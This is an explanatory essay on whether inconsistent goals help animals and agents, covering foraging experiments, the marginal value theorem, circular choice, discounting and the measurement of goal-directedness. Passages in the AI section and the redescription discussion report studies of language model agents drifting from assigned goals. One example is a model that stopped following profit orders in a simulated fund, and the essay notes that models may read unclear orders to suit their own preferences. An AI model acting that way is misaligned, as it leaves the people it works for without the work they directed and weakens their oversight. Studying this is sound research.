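# Is goal inconsistency a functional adaptation that capable agents need?

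## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a gerbil or a trading program. Theories of choice usually start from an ideal agent whose choices all serve one stable ranking of outcomes. Animals and people often seem very different from this ideal. They drop tasks that are going well, get bored, want different things when hungry than when full, and sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers in biology, psychology and AI disagree about whether this inconsistency is a flaw of limited brains or helps animals and people cope with an uncertain world.

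A foraging experiment shows the simplest version of the behaviour. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) gave 52 people and 18 gerbils versions of the same problem. The people searched a cluttered screen for target items, each worth money, and could press a button at any time for a fresh screen. The gerbils poked their noses into one of two food spouts and could walk to the other. In both versions, the current spot yielded less and less the longer the forager stayed. The researchers estimate that the gerbils typically left a spot while it was still yielding food at or above their average rate for the session.

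People who spent more time on each screen earned less overall, with correlations of −0.72 in an ordinary laboratory and −0.65 in a brain scanner. The half who were slowest to give up searched without success for about ten seconds before moving on, compared with four for the rest, and they did significantly worse. The experimenters did not assign anyone to stay longer, so part of the correlation may arise because slow searchers would both stay longer and earn less. The gerbils showed no such correlation, but they also differed little from one another in how long they stayed.

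Leaving a task that still brings rewards can therefore be functional, but it can also be a defect. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland taught a raccoon to put a token into a machine for food. The raccoon learned quickly, but then began to hold on to the token, and eventually let go only after much hesitation. Rats with access to both food and a running wheel can develop a habit of running before they eat, which wastes energy. The explanation in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* is that the token and the wheel gain value for the animal because they predict food, and inborn predispositions then direct useless actions towards them. An observer who saw only that the raccoon had stopped putting tokens into the machine could not tell whether it had switched to a more useful activity.

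### Two strengths of the claim

The idea that shifting motivation is useful has a weak and a strong form. The weak claim is that in some uncertain environments, an agent whose motivation shifts does better than one whose motivation stays fixed. The strong claim is that capable agents need shifting motivation, so any agent that can succeed across a wide range of uncertain situations will have it.

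One well-understood environment in which the shifting agent beats realistic rivals is enough to establish the weak claim. A capable agent that has one fixed goal and switches tasks as well as the gerbils do would refute the strong claim, because that claim covers every possible design. Most of the animal evidence bears only on the weak claim, since it concerns what evolution happened to produce and not what it could have produced.

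### Goals, costs and learning

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it serves another goal. The people in the search experiment wanted targets because targets earned them money, and they presumably wanted the money for something else. People's instrumental goals can change throughout the day without any change in their terminal goals.

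An agent is coherent when its choices all serve one stable ranking of outcomes. A coherent agent can still eat, sleep, work and flirt at different times, provided one ranking explains when it does each. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates the disadvantage of incoherence with two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat. They will cover less distance in any direction than either would alone.

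Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative an agent gives up by doing what it is doing. Wilke et al. (2009) give the example of a bird that has eaten nearly all the berries on a bush. Staying wastes time because the next berry takes too long to find, but if the bird leaves bushes too early, it spends too much of its day flying between them. If the bush now yields two berries a minute and the bird averages five a minute over the whole day, flights included, each further minute on the bush gains two berries and gives up five. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov turned this reasoning into a rule, the marginal value theorem, by which the bird should leave when its current rate of return drops below its overall average. Wolfe, in *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time*, reports that the theorem describes people well in basic laboratory foraging tasks. Some psychologists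 think boredom signals opportunity cost.

The bird in this example knows its average, but an agent often does not know what the alternatives are worth. It must then choose between exploitation (using the best option it knows) and exploration (trying options to learn about them). In the experiment by Güldener and colleagues, a fresh spot initially had a 100, 75 or 50 per cent chance of yielding a reward, and people could learn which kind it was only by sampling it. They tended to stay longer after each find, which makes sense because a find is evidence that the spot is rich.

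Engineers meet the same problem in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning rule then makes actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. The designer specifies what earns reward, and the agent's behaviour emerges over many rounds. An agent that always repeats its best action so far can get stuck. If the first lever it tries gives a reward of 1, it may never discover that another gives 10. Designers therefore build in some exploration, most simply by making the agent act at random a small part of the time.

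Training keeps or discards an agent's behaviours according to reward, roughly as evolution does according to reproductive success. The agent itself need not pursue reward, just as a gerbil looks for seeds without thinking about how many descendants it will have.

### Adaptation and by-product

A functional adaptation is a trait that selection or training kept because it improved performance. Showing that a trait is one requires evidence that it outperformed realistic alternatives in the environment where selection or training took place. A plausible explanation of how the trait might be useful is not enough.

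A model's result can depend on which decision rules it compares. Regularity is the principle that adding a third option should never make an agent choose either of the original two more often. A team led by Waksberg built a model in which animals that broke this principle outcompeted animals that kept it. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that none of the competing rules let an animal's choice depend on its current energy reserves, so the best rule was missing from the comparison. Shifting motivation has to outperform rules that keep a fixed goal but respond to the agent's own condition. For example, an animal could always pursue survival but take more risks when its reserves run low.

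The environment matters just as much. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, ask why animals sometimes decide badly if natural selection favours rules that perform well. They concentrate on two explanations. The first is that bad decisions are a side effect of selection acting on a rule's overall performance. Several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. The second is that researchers misjudged which decision was best because they studied it in too simple a setting.

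Impatience in the laboratory is plausibly a side effect of a rule that works well in the wild. Suppose a bird can choose two units of food after 5 seconds or four units after 15 seconds, with a 30-second pause before the next choice. A bird that counts only the time from choice to food compares 0.4 units per second with about 0.27, and takes the small reward. Over the full cycle, including the pause, the large reward is better, because it brings in about 0.09 units per second and the small one about 0.06. In a natural patch of food, every delay follows a choice and ends in food, so the short-sighted rule picks the same option as the full calculation. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* sets out this hypothesis and supports it with the finding that animals mostly ignore delays that come after a reward. On this account, the rule is an adaptation, and impatience is what it produces in a setting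 it did not evolve in. Kacelnik, a behavioural ecologist, makes the same point about brood parasitism, in which birds such as cuckoos leave their eggs in other birds' nests. Feeding whatever begs in the nest is a good rule on average, but it harms a bird that is raising a cuckoo.

Houston and colleagues take their main example from the matching law. An animal matches when it divides its choices among options in proportion to the rewards it has collected from each. A pigeon that gets 70 per cent of its food from the left key makes 70 per cent of its pecks there, which means a peck succeeds equally often on either key. Researchers first saw matching in pigeons and later in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans, according to *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*. Herrnstein notes in *Rational Choice Theory* that matching yields the greatest possible reward in some environments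 but not in others.

Matching can give a pigeon fewer rewards than another split of its pecks would. Suppose key A succeeds with probability 1 − x, where x is the share of pecks the pigeon gives it, so A succeeds less often the more the bird uses it. Key B always succeeds with probability 0.4. The success rates are equal at x = 0.6, where a matching pigeon gets 0.4 rewards per peck. A pigeon that gave A only 30 per cent of its pecks would get 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49. Matching falls short because it equalises the average return on each key, whereas getting the most rewards requires equal marginal returns, meaning what one more peck would add.

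Matching may be a side effect of a rule that does well elsewhere, or the researchers may have misjudged the optimum. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) argue for the second explanation in *Melioration as rational choice*. Melioration is the habit of moving towards whichever option currently pays better per try, and it tends to end in matching. They calculate that an unbiased learner, uncertain about how its environment works, would adopt melioration as the best strategy for long-term gain. The pigeon in the example above loses out only compared with a pigeon that already knows the formula for key A. The distinction matters for the claim about motivation. An agent that evolved or trained in the new setting would do better without a quirk that is a side effect, but if the researchers misjudged the optimum, the quirk was useful all along.

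Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50 per cent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent solution than bees that never had anything better. In nature, a drop in food quality may help predict future conditions. Standard laboratory procedures remove any connection between past and future conditions, so the same response looks irrational there. Fawcett and colleagues point out that one adaptive explanation does not rule out others, but they derive a testable prediction from theirs, that many such biases should be strongest in species that evolved where conditions fluctuate strongly. Studies have found this contrast effect in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Biologists still lack most of the data needed to tell whether these differences fit the prediction.

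*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a study of biased choices in monkeys, states the weak claim more boldly by saying that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence". This is true in the sense that selection favours consistency only where it helps an animal reproduce. It does not follow that any particular inconsistency helps, and the study leaves the effect of these biases on fitness to future research.

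### Why AI researchers care

Many accounts of risk from AI assume that a sufficiently capable system will pursue one fixed goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final, or terminal, goal, which makes it easy to imagine a brilliant system with a single alien aim. The forum post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* questions the assumption that such a system has one terminal goal and will never change it if left to itself. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, likewise calls the single, coherent goal a hidden assumption of pessimistic arguments in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He also holds that AI systems become more coherent over the long term as they become able to complete longer tasks. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues,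 studies whether current systems gradually depart from the goals people assign them. If the strong claim is true, the fixed-goal picture is wrong about the most capable systems, but the weak claim alone doesn't settle whether the picture is right.

### Shifting behaviour and shifting goals

The gerbils' behaviour doesn't require their goals to change. A gerbil wants food at both spouts, and it moves because moving gets it more. Stranger-looking choices can have equally simple causes. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004) describes work by Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, who suggest that some apparent breaches of rationality arose because experimenters had unknowingly put their animals in different physiological states. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show in theory that even a forager with a single goal can make choices that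 look inconsistent. By contrast, a pianist who has played for years for the love of it might stop caring about music and take up sailing for its own sake, with no further aim that both pursuits serve. Goal inconsistency refers only to a shift in goals, like the pianist's, or a conflict between them.

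## What counts as an inconsistent goal

An observer can see an agent's choices but must infer its goals. Seven patterns of behaviour commonly lead people to think an agent's goals are inconsistent, and some are much better evidence than others.

| Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intransitive choice | The agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A | A commuter picks the bus over the tram, the tram over the bicycle, and the bicycle over the bus |
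| Dependence on irrelevant alternatives | Adding an option that the agent does not choose changes its preference between the others | A shopper prefers a cheap camera to a mid-priced one, but buys the mid-priced one once the shop adds an expensive one |
| State-dependent preference | The agent's preference changes with its own condition | A diner prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb after it |
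| Reversal over time | The agent's preference between two dated outcomes flips as the dates approach | In February a taxpayer prefers seven hours of paperwork on 1 April to eight hours on 15 April, but postpones it when April comes |
| Conflicting drives | The agent wants several things for their own sake, and they favour different actions | John wants to see a film, but his mother will be disappointed if he goes out |
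| Drift | The agent gradually departs from a goal it had or received | A trading program with orders to maximise profit slowly moves its money into low-emission stocks |
| Random variation | The agent chooses differently although nothing relevant has changed | A chess player meets the same position twice and plays different moves |

A stable ranking must be transitive, so an agent that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Standard decision theory also requires completeness, meaning the agent can compare every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality does not require completeness, though most decision theorists want any gaps in a ranking to be fillable without breaking transitivity. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music has an incomplete ranking, which is different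 from an inconsistent one.

Intransitive choice contradicts any fixed ranking, provided the options and the agent's state and information stay the same throughout. So does dependence on irrelevant alternatives, because adding a third camera to a display cannot change the order of the first two in a fixed ranking. For agents whose choices vary, *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) distinguishes a strict and a lenient version of independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose an animal chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and a new option C then attracts 20 per cent of its choices. Under the strict version, the constant-ratio rule, A and B must stay at three to two, so their shares fall to 48 and 32 per cent. Under the lenient version, regularity, neither share may rise. An animal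 that drew one of several rankings at random before each choice could break the constant-ratio rule but never regularity. A breach of regularity is therefore stronger evidence that the set of available options affects what the animal prefers.

If an agent's preference reverses over time, though it has learned nothing relevant and its condition has not changed, the reversal contradicts a stable ranking. Preferences that depend on the agent's state are compatible with a stable ranking, since "lamb while hungry" and "lamb while full" can have different places in it. Conflicting drives are also compatible with a stable ranking if the agent always trades them off in the same way. For example, if John always assigns the film a value of 5 and his mother's disappointment a value of −3, his two desires fit into a single ranking. The example comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that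 people are moved by the properties of an outcome, such as being fun or disappointing someone, and not by the outcome as a whole.

Random variation in an agent's choices is weak evidence about its goals. A chess player who makes different moves in the same position may have wanted to win both times and thought the moves equally good, or may have blundered once. Blunders make a player's choices less coherent without giving the player a second goal.

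Drift is harder to classify. Arike and colleagues measure it by comparing an AI system's behavior with its instructions, not with its earlier goals. A night guard who starts to skip patrols has drifted from his employer's goal, but he may only ever have wanted an easy wage. Drift is goal inconsistency only if the agent first pursued the goal for its own sake and then stopped.

### The redescription test

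To help distinguish inconsistent goals from behaviour that only looks inconsistent, an observer can list the agent's choices and record its condition, beliefs and options at the time of each. If one fixed goal explains all the choices, the agent's goal stayed the same while its behaviour changed.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences no longer look circular once the observer accounts for how full she was at each point. They also describe a guest who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, but takes an apple when there are equal numbers of each. Taking the last apple would have been rude, so the contents of the basket changed the consequences of the choice.

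The same researchers applied the test to starlings. The birds' preference between two better options seemed to depend on which poor third option they had trained with. The third option also changed how much the birds ate, and when the researchers evened out the amounts with extra food, the effect on preference disappeared. Each group had only six birds and the original effect was borderline (p = 0.06), but varying the amount of food alone, with no third option, clearly changed the birds' preference (p < 0.01).

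Beliefs can have the same effect as hunger. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, take over a simulated investment fund from a weaker model that had stopped following its orders to maximise profit. GPT-5-mini struggled to bring the whole fund back in line with those orders, but did so consistently once they stated clearly that it had to use the entire budget, including stocks already in the fund. A model with one goal and a mistaken belief about its orders would behave like this. However, the researchers point out that a model might also interpret unclear orders to suit preferences it already has.

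### How redescription can explain too much

If an observer may describe outcomes as finely as they like, every agent passes the test for consistency. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates the problem with Maurice, an imaginary person invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle. If the observer splits "home" into "home without being a coward" and "home as a coward", the preferences fit a ranking, with the first at the top, followed by Rome, mountaineering and then the second. This seems a fair description of what Maurice cares about.

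Herb wants only the highest return on his investments, but because of odd feelings about particular pairings, he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His preferences can still be ranked consistently if the same share counts as a different option when the alternative is different. "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" then goes at the top of the list and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom. Any other circular preferences can be ranked the same way.

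Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows that any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function, which is a numerical score for how much an agent values each outcome. His construction starts with any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of events. The utility function gives 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so an agent that follows the policy gets the highest possible score. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the utility of twitching in exactly that way. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, likewise note that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories of actions.

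Shah was criticising the argument that because intelligent agents maximise utility, advanced AI must be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a version of that argument. The construction is just as much of a problem for people who think that goals are often inconsistent, because if every policy maximises something, no amount of circling or reversing could show that an animal lacks a single stable goal.

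Philosophers have looked for a rule that allows Maurice's redescription and forbids Herb's. Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Applying this rule requires deciding which preferences are rational. In Filipović's variation, Maurice rejects staying at home because he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to treat staying at home as two different outcomes.

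James Dreier suggests asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between the mountains and a stay at home that involved no cowardice. If he would stay at home, his preferences really are transitive. Filipović objects that Herb can give suitable answers to hypothetical questions too. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes the opposite case, a traveller who seems reasonable but fails Dreier's test. She avoids Rome only when she could have stayed at home, because having had that option would make her homesick there.

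Mamou answers that a description must include everything the agent cares about from the start. But Herb does care about the pairings, so he passes again. Filipović concludes that any rule either lets the agent's own concerns decide which outcomes are different, and so allows almost anything, or needs a separate theory of which concerns count.

### Limits that make the test useful

These philosophers want to know whether an agent is rational, but an observer who only wants to know whether one goal explains the agent's behaviour can use more practical limits.

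One approach is to rank the results of choices, and to consider the other available options only where they change those results or what the agent knows. Maurice's shame at being a coward counts as a result, and other people could detect it without watching him choose holidays. Herb's Fiat shares earn the same return whatever he turned down to get them, so his choices cannot all serve the goal of a high return. If he would be miserable holding Fiat after rejecting Volkswagen, then a high return is not his only goal.

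The observer should also fix the list of outcomes before looking at the agent's choices. Otherwise, the observer could keep splitting options until every choice has its own entry, and any pattern of choices would fit a ranking. Ten fixed options make 45 pairs, and an agent could choose between them in about 35 trillion different patterns. Only about 3.6 million of those patterns, or roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking, so choices that do fit one are evidence that the agent has a stable ranking.

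How an agent prepares for its own later choices can also show whether its goals are inconsistent. A hiker who has just eaten a large breakfast still packs lunch, because even when full she takes account of what she will want when hungry. But a smoker might give his cigarettes to a friend in the morning and beg for them back at night. In the morning he ranks an evening of craving without cigarettes above the same evening with them, and at night he reverses that ranking. Adding his craving to the description of the outcomes doesn't remove the inconsistency, because both outcomes already include it.

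*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) builds a limit of this kind into a formal measure. The measure scores a system by how well its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is optimising a particular utility function. When the function is unknown, the measure considers only a stated family of candidates, such as all functions of whether a mouse in a maze gets the cheese. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the single best path gets the highest.

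The result still depends on which candidate goals are considered. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that if the maze has no cheese, random wandering is as good a strategy as any, so we cannot tell from the mouse's behaviour there whether it wants cheese. In their view, nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score reflects only how well a chosen model fits the system.

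Whether we judge that a goal has shifted can depend on which candidate goals we consider. A mouse that abandons brie for cheddar has changed its goal if the candidates are particular cheeses, but not if the only candidate is cheese in general. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no neutral list of candidates, but different candidates often predict different behaviour, so more observations can help decide between them. For example, a pianist who took up sailing might have had one goal throughout, such as mastering something difficult. In that case, the pianist should have switched years earlier if a better chance to master something else came up.

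### Goals an agent represents

A goal that predicts an agent's behaviour may exist only in the observer's description. An agent represents a goal if something inside it stands for the outcome and guides its choices, so that changing this internal state would redirect the agent towards a different outcome. Otherwise, the agent only acts as if it had the goal. For example, a delivery robot that stores its destination can look for another route when a road closes, but one that stores only a list of turns gets stuck, even though it reaches the same address when the roads are open.

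An animal's as-if goal can differ from the things it pursues for their own sake. A bird acts as if it wanted to raise its own young until a cuckoo exploits its feeding rule. An animal might have a dozen separate urges that, in the habitat where it evolved, together produce behaviour that fits the single goal of reproduction. Its as-if goal would then be coherent even though the things it pursues for their own sake conflict. An agent can therefore perform well in a familiar environment and still have inconsistent goals.

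Researchers can examine the internal activity of AI systems as well as their behaviour. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the internal activity of neural networks to distinguish those trained on sparse objectives, which reward few outcomes, from those trained on dense ones. They treat sparse objectives as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that such methods start from examples people already regard as goal-directed and rely on the classifier to generalise from them. It is also difficult to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one using a classifier, just as it is from behaviour. Internal evidence can still help when two designs behave identically, as the delivery robots do until a road closes.

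### Impatience that looks like a reversal

The hardest cases involve beliefs that change as time passes. People and animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which is called discounting. One reason is that the reward may disappear in the meantime. As the blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains, a reward with a 60 per cent chance of arriving should be worth 60 per cent of the same reward now. If the risk of loss per unit of time, called the hazard rate, is constant and known, each extra day of waiting reduces the reward's value by the same proportion. This is exponential discounting. It never reverses a preference between two rewards, because postponing both equally shrinks their values by the same factor.

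In 1998 Peter Sozou considered an agent that faces a constant hazard rate but doesn't know what it is. Suppose the agent's initial beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per day, so that low rates are likeliest and high rates increasingly unlikely. At a known rate λ, the chance that the reward survives t days is e^(−λt). Averaging over the agent's beliefs gives

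∫₀^∞ 10e^(−10λ) · e^(−λt) dλ = 10/(10 + t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t).

This is a hyperbolic discount curve. It falls quickly at first and then flattens, because a reward that is still available after a long time was probably at low risk all along.

Given a choice between 10 units today and 15 in ten days, this agent takes the 10, because the later reward is worth 15/2 = 7.5 to it. Given a choice between 10 units in thirty days and 15 in forty, it prefers the 15, because these are worth 10/4 = 2.5 and 15/5 = 3.0. The agent will apparently change its mind in thirty days, when the second choice has become 10 now or 15 in ten days.

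An agent that learns from experience will still choose to wait after thirty days. If both rewards are still there, high hazard rates have become less plausible. The agent's estimate of the mean hazard rate falls from 0.1 to 1/(10 + 30) = 0.025 per day, which is a change in its beliefs and not in its goal. The discount factor for ten more days is now 1/(1 + 0.025 × 10) = 0.8, so the reward of 15 is worth 12 and the agent waits, as it planned.

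A hyperbolic discounter that reapplies the original curve each day does reverse its preference. After thirty days it again values the 15 at 7.5 and takes the 10, abandoning its plan although it has had no bad news. The two agents give identical answers on the first day, so a questionnaire given that day cannot distinguish them. In a survey by Ainslie and Haslam, most people said they would prefer a $100 cheque now to a $200 cheque in two years, but the same people did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight. Researchers often call this a preference reversal, but Ainslie and Haslam did not ask them again six years later.

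Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that the term covers two things: greater patience about choices that lie further off, and a change of mind about one choice as it approaches. Sozou's model explains only the first. For the taxpayer in the table, it predicts the opposite of what many people do. As April approaches and the tax remains, the taxpayer has less hope of escaping it, and so should become more determined to do the seven hours on 1 April.

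Dasgupta and Maskin show that an agent with one fixed goal can change its mind if it is uncertain when a reward will arrive. They describe a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. To put numbers on their model, suppose that raspberries worth 10 are due to ripen on day 10 and blackberries worth 13 on day 15. Crows strip the fruit at a rate of 0.1 per day, and each fruit has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on any earlier day. At the start, the blackberries are worth about 5.8 and the raspberries 5.0, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened just before day 10, much of the chance that the blackberries will ripen early has gone. They are now worth about 9.1 and the raspberries almost 10, so the bird switches. It would gain nothing by committing in advance to the blackberry bush.

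Some pigeons learned to bind themselves to a choice. In experiments by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green and by George Ainslie, as Dasgupta and Maskin summarise them, pigeons chose between a small early reward and a larger later one, and could switch afterwards unless they had pecked a third key at the start. Few birds used this key often in early rounds. Those that came to use it regularly were mostly birds that had often chosen the larger reward and then switched to the smaller one. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that the urge to switch evolved in settings where food might come early, which never happened in the laboratory. With practice, the birds learned to block an urge that left them with less food. Their early choice and later urge were in real conflict because they ranked the same two rewards differently. The birds need not have understood this, since they could learn by trial and error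 that pecking the key led to more food.

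## Foraging animals that switch, leave and reverse their choices

A bird whose only aim is to eat as much as possible still has to change what it is doing many times a day, because food runs out in one place and turns up in another, and because the bird gets fuller. Biologists use foraging theory to work out which feeding decisions would bring an animal the most food or the best chance of survival. They can compare the answers with what animals do, to see how much of the switching and reversing can be explained by one fixed goal.

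### When to leave a patch

Charnov's marginal value theorem, the rule for the bird on the berry bush, follows from a short calculation. Suppose that all patches of food are alike. A bird takes T minutes to reach a patch, and after t minutes there it has gathered F(t) units of food. F rises ever more slowly, because the bird is using the patch up. Each round of travelling and feeding takes T + t minutes, so in the long run the bird gains

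R(t) = F(t)/(T + t)

units per minute. At the best leaving time, staying a moment longer would neither raise nor lower R, so the derivative of R is zero. That means F′(t)(T + t) − F(t) = 0, or

F′(t) = F(t)/(T + t).

The left side is what the patch yields at that moment, and the right side is the bird's average yield over the whole round, including travel. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* gives the theorem in this form and says that F should count food minus what the bird uses up getting it.

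For example, suppose a patch has 100 berries and F(t) = 100(1 − e^(−0.1t)), so the bird finds roughly a tenth of the remaining berries each minute. The patch yields 10e^(−0.1t) berries a minute, and the condition for leaving simplifies to e^(0.1t) = 1 + (T + t)/10. If the next patch is 5 minutes away, the best stay is 8.6 minutes. The bird leaves with 58 berries, when the yield has fallen to 4.2 a minute, the bird's average including travel time. If the next patch is 20 minutes away, the best stay is 15 minutes, and the bird leaves with 78 berries at a yield of 2.2 a minute.

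| Minutes spent in each patch | Berries per minute with 5 minutes' travel | Berries per minute with 20 minutes' travel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 8.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Suppose the bird occasionally comes across a patch with only half as many berries, too rarely to affect its average. This patch starts at 5 berries a minute. Where journeys are short, the bird should leave after about 1.6 minutes, when the yield falls to 4.2 berries a minute. Where journeys are long, it should stay for about 8.1 minutes. The bird wants the same thing in both woods and stays for different times only because its alternatives differ, though an observer who compared its visits to two identical poor patches might think it had lost interest in berries in the wood where it left early.

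Birds can use simple rules to come close to the best length of stay without calculating it. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these rules, such as leaving after a fixed number of items, a fixed time, or a certain time without finding food. A bird that always left after 8.6 minutes would do perfectly in the habitat with short journeys and lose only about 9 per cent in the one with long journeys. A bird that left after about 14 seconds without a berry would also leave poor patches sooner, though its limit would need to rise to about 27 seconds where journeys are long.

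In *Research on re-searching*, people who picked virtual berries also left patches near the point the theorem predicts, though some stayed too long, as foragers in other studies often do. The gerbils that Güldener and colleagues watched tended to leave early. Neither error is much evidence of a second goal, because small errors make little difference to how much food a forager gets. In the example with short journeys, a bird that stays 15 minutes instead of 8.6 gets only 8 per cent less food.

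### How one goal can produce circular choices

The marginal value theorem applies where eating steadily uses up the food, as *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* notes. But food can also disappear before the forager gets to it. McNamara and colleagues modelled a forager that maximises its long-term rate of gain when options may vanish or reappear. They found that the best policy can be to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. According to the University of Bristol, where they worked, the result assumes that the options available now indicate which will be available soon, and that at least one of them takes a different amount of time to eat from the others.

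The invented example below is simpler than their model but depends on the same two features. A forager sees two of these three items and must decide which to eat first.

| Item | Food value | Time to eat | Average time before it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |
| B | 1 | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
| C | 4 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

Each item faces a constant risk of vanishing until the forager starts to eat it, and no new items appear. The forager tries to maximize the total amount of food it can expect to get. If an item lasts L minutes on average, the chance that it is still there after h minutes is e^(−h/L).

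- Between A and B, the forager should start with A. Eating A first gives 2 + 1 × e^(−10) = 2.00, because B will almost certainly have gone ten minutes later. Eating B first gives 1 + 2 × e^(−1) = 1.74.
- Between B and C, it should start with B, which gives 1 + 4 × e^(−0.01) = 4.96. Starting with C gives 4 + 1 × e^(−1) = 4.37. B takes only six seconds to eat, and C will probably wait.
- Between C and A, it should start with C, which gives 4 + 2 × e^(−10) = 4.00. Starting with A gives 2 + 4 × e^(−1) = 3.47, because C may well vanish during the long meal.

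These choices form a circle, although the forager has one goal and makes no mistakes. When all three items are present, the best first choice is B, with an expected total of 4.97, compared with 4.37 for C and 3.47 for A. So the forager takes A when only A and B are present, but takes B when C is added. This raises B's share of first choices from 0 to 100 per cent, which violates regularity, the weaker of the two principles about irrelevant alternatives.

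The circle disappears once we compare plans instead of items. From best to worst, the six plans are "B, then C if it is still there" (worth 4.96), "C, then B" (4.37), "C, then A" (4.00), "A, then C" (3.47), "A, then B" (2.00) and "B, then A" (1.74). Each pair of items offers the forager two of these plans, and it always picks the one worth more. The economist Herbert Gintis made a similar point about the Bristol model in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), saying that the choices seem to break the rules only because there are really more than three options. The forager therefore passes the redescription test, and the test is fair because food eaten was chosen as the outcome before anyone looked at the forager's choices.

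An experimenter could test whether a real animal's circular choices have this cause by always removing the item it rejects and giving the animal time to learn that this happens. A forager that wants the most food in total should then take C over both A and B, and A over B. If the animal still chooses in a circle, its choices don't serve that goal. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist who found context-dependent choice in a slime mould, suggested a related experiment to Nature News, in which animals forage for items with different chances of disappearing and reappearing.

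The model shows that a single goal can produce circular choices, but not that real circular choices usually arise this way. Peter Trimmer, one of its creators, accepts that errors are a very simple explanation for behaviour that looks irrational. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, by Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, shows that circular (intransitive) choices can improve accuracy, and so earnings, when random activity in the brain disturbs the decision. The goal of earning the most stays fixed here too.

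### Choosing between foods and deciding whether to keep looking

Latty also pointed out that animals rarely encounter all their options at once. A starling walks through short grass, stops briefly to probe for grubs, and walks on. When it finds signs of a grub, it usually has to decide whether to dig or keep searching, and the better choice depends on how good the surroundings are. But when it finds signs of two grubs at once, the bird should generally choose the better grub, wherever it is searching.

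Freidin and Kacelnik (2011), in *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings*, tested eight starlings on both kinds of decision. The birds learned to peck at four symbols, each of which brought two food pellets after a fixed delay. The symbols with delays of 3 and 8 seconds appeared in one block of time, the rich context, and those with delays of 13 and 35 seconds in another, the poor context. The colour of the light that started each trial indicated the context in one condition but not in the other.

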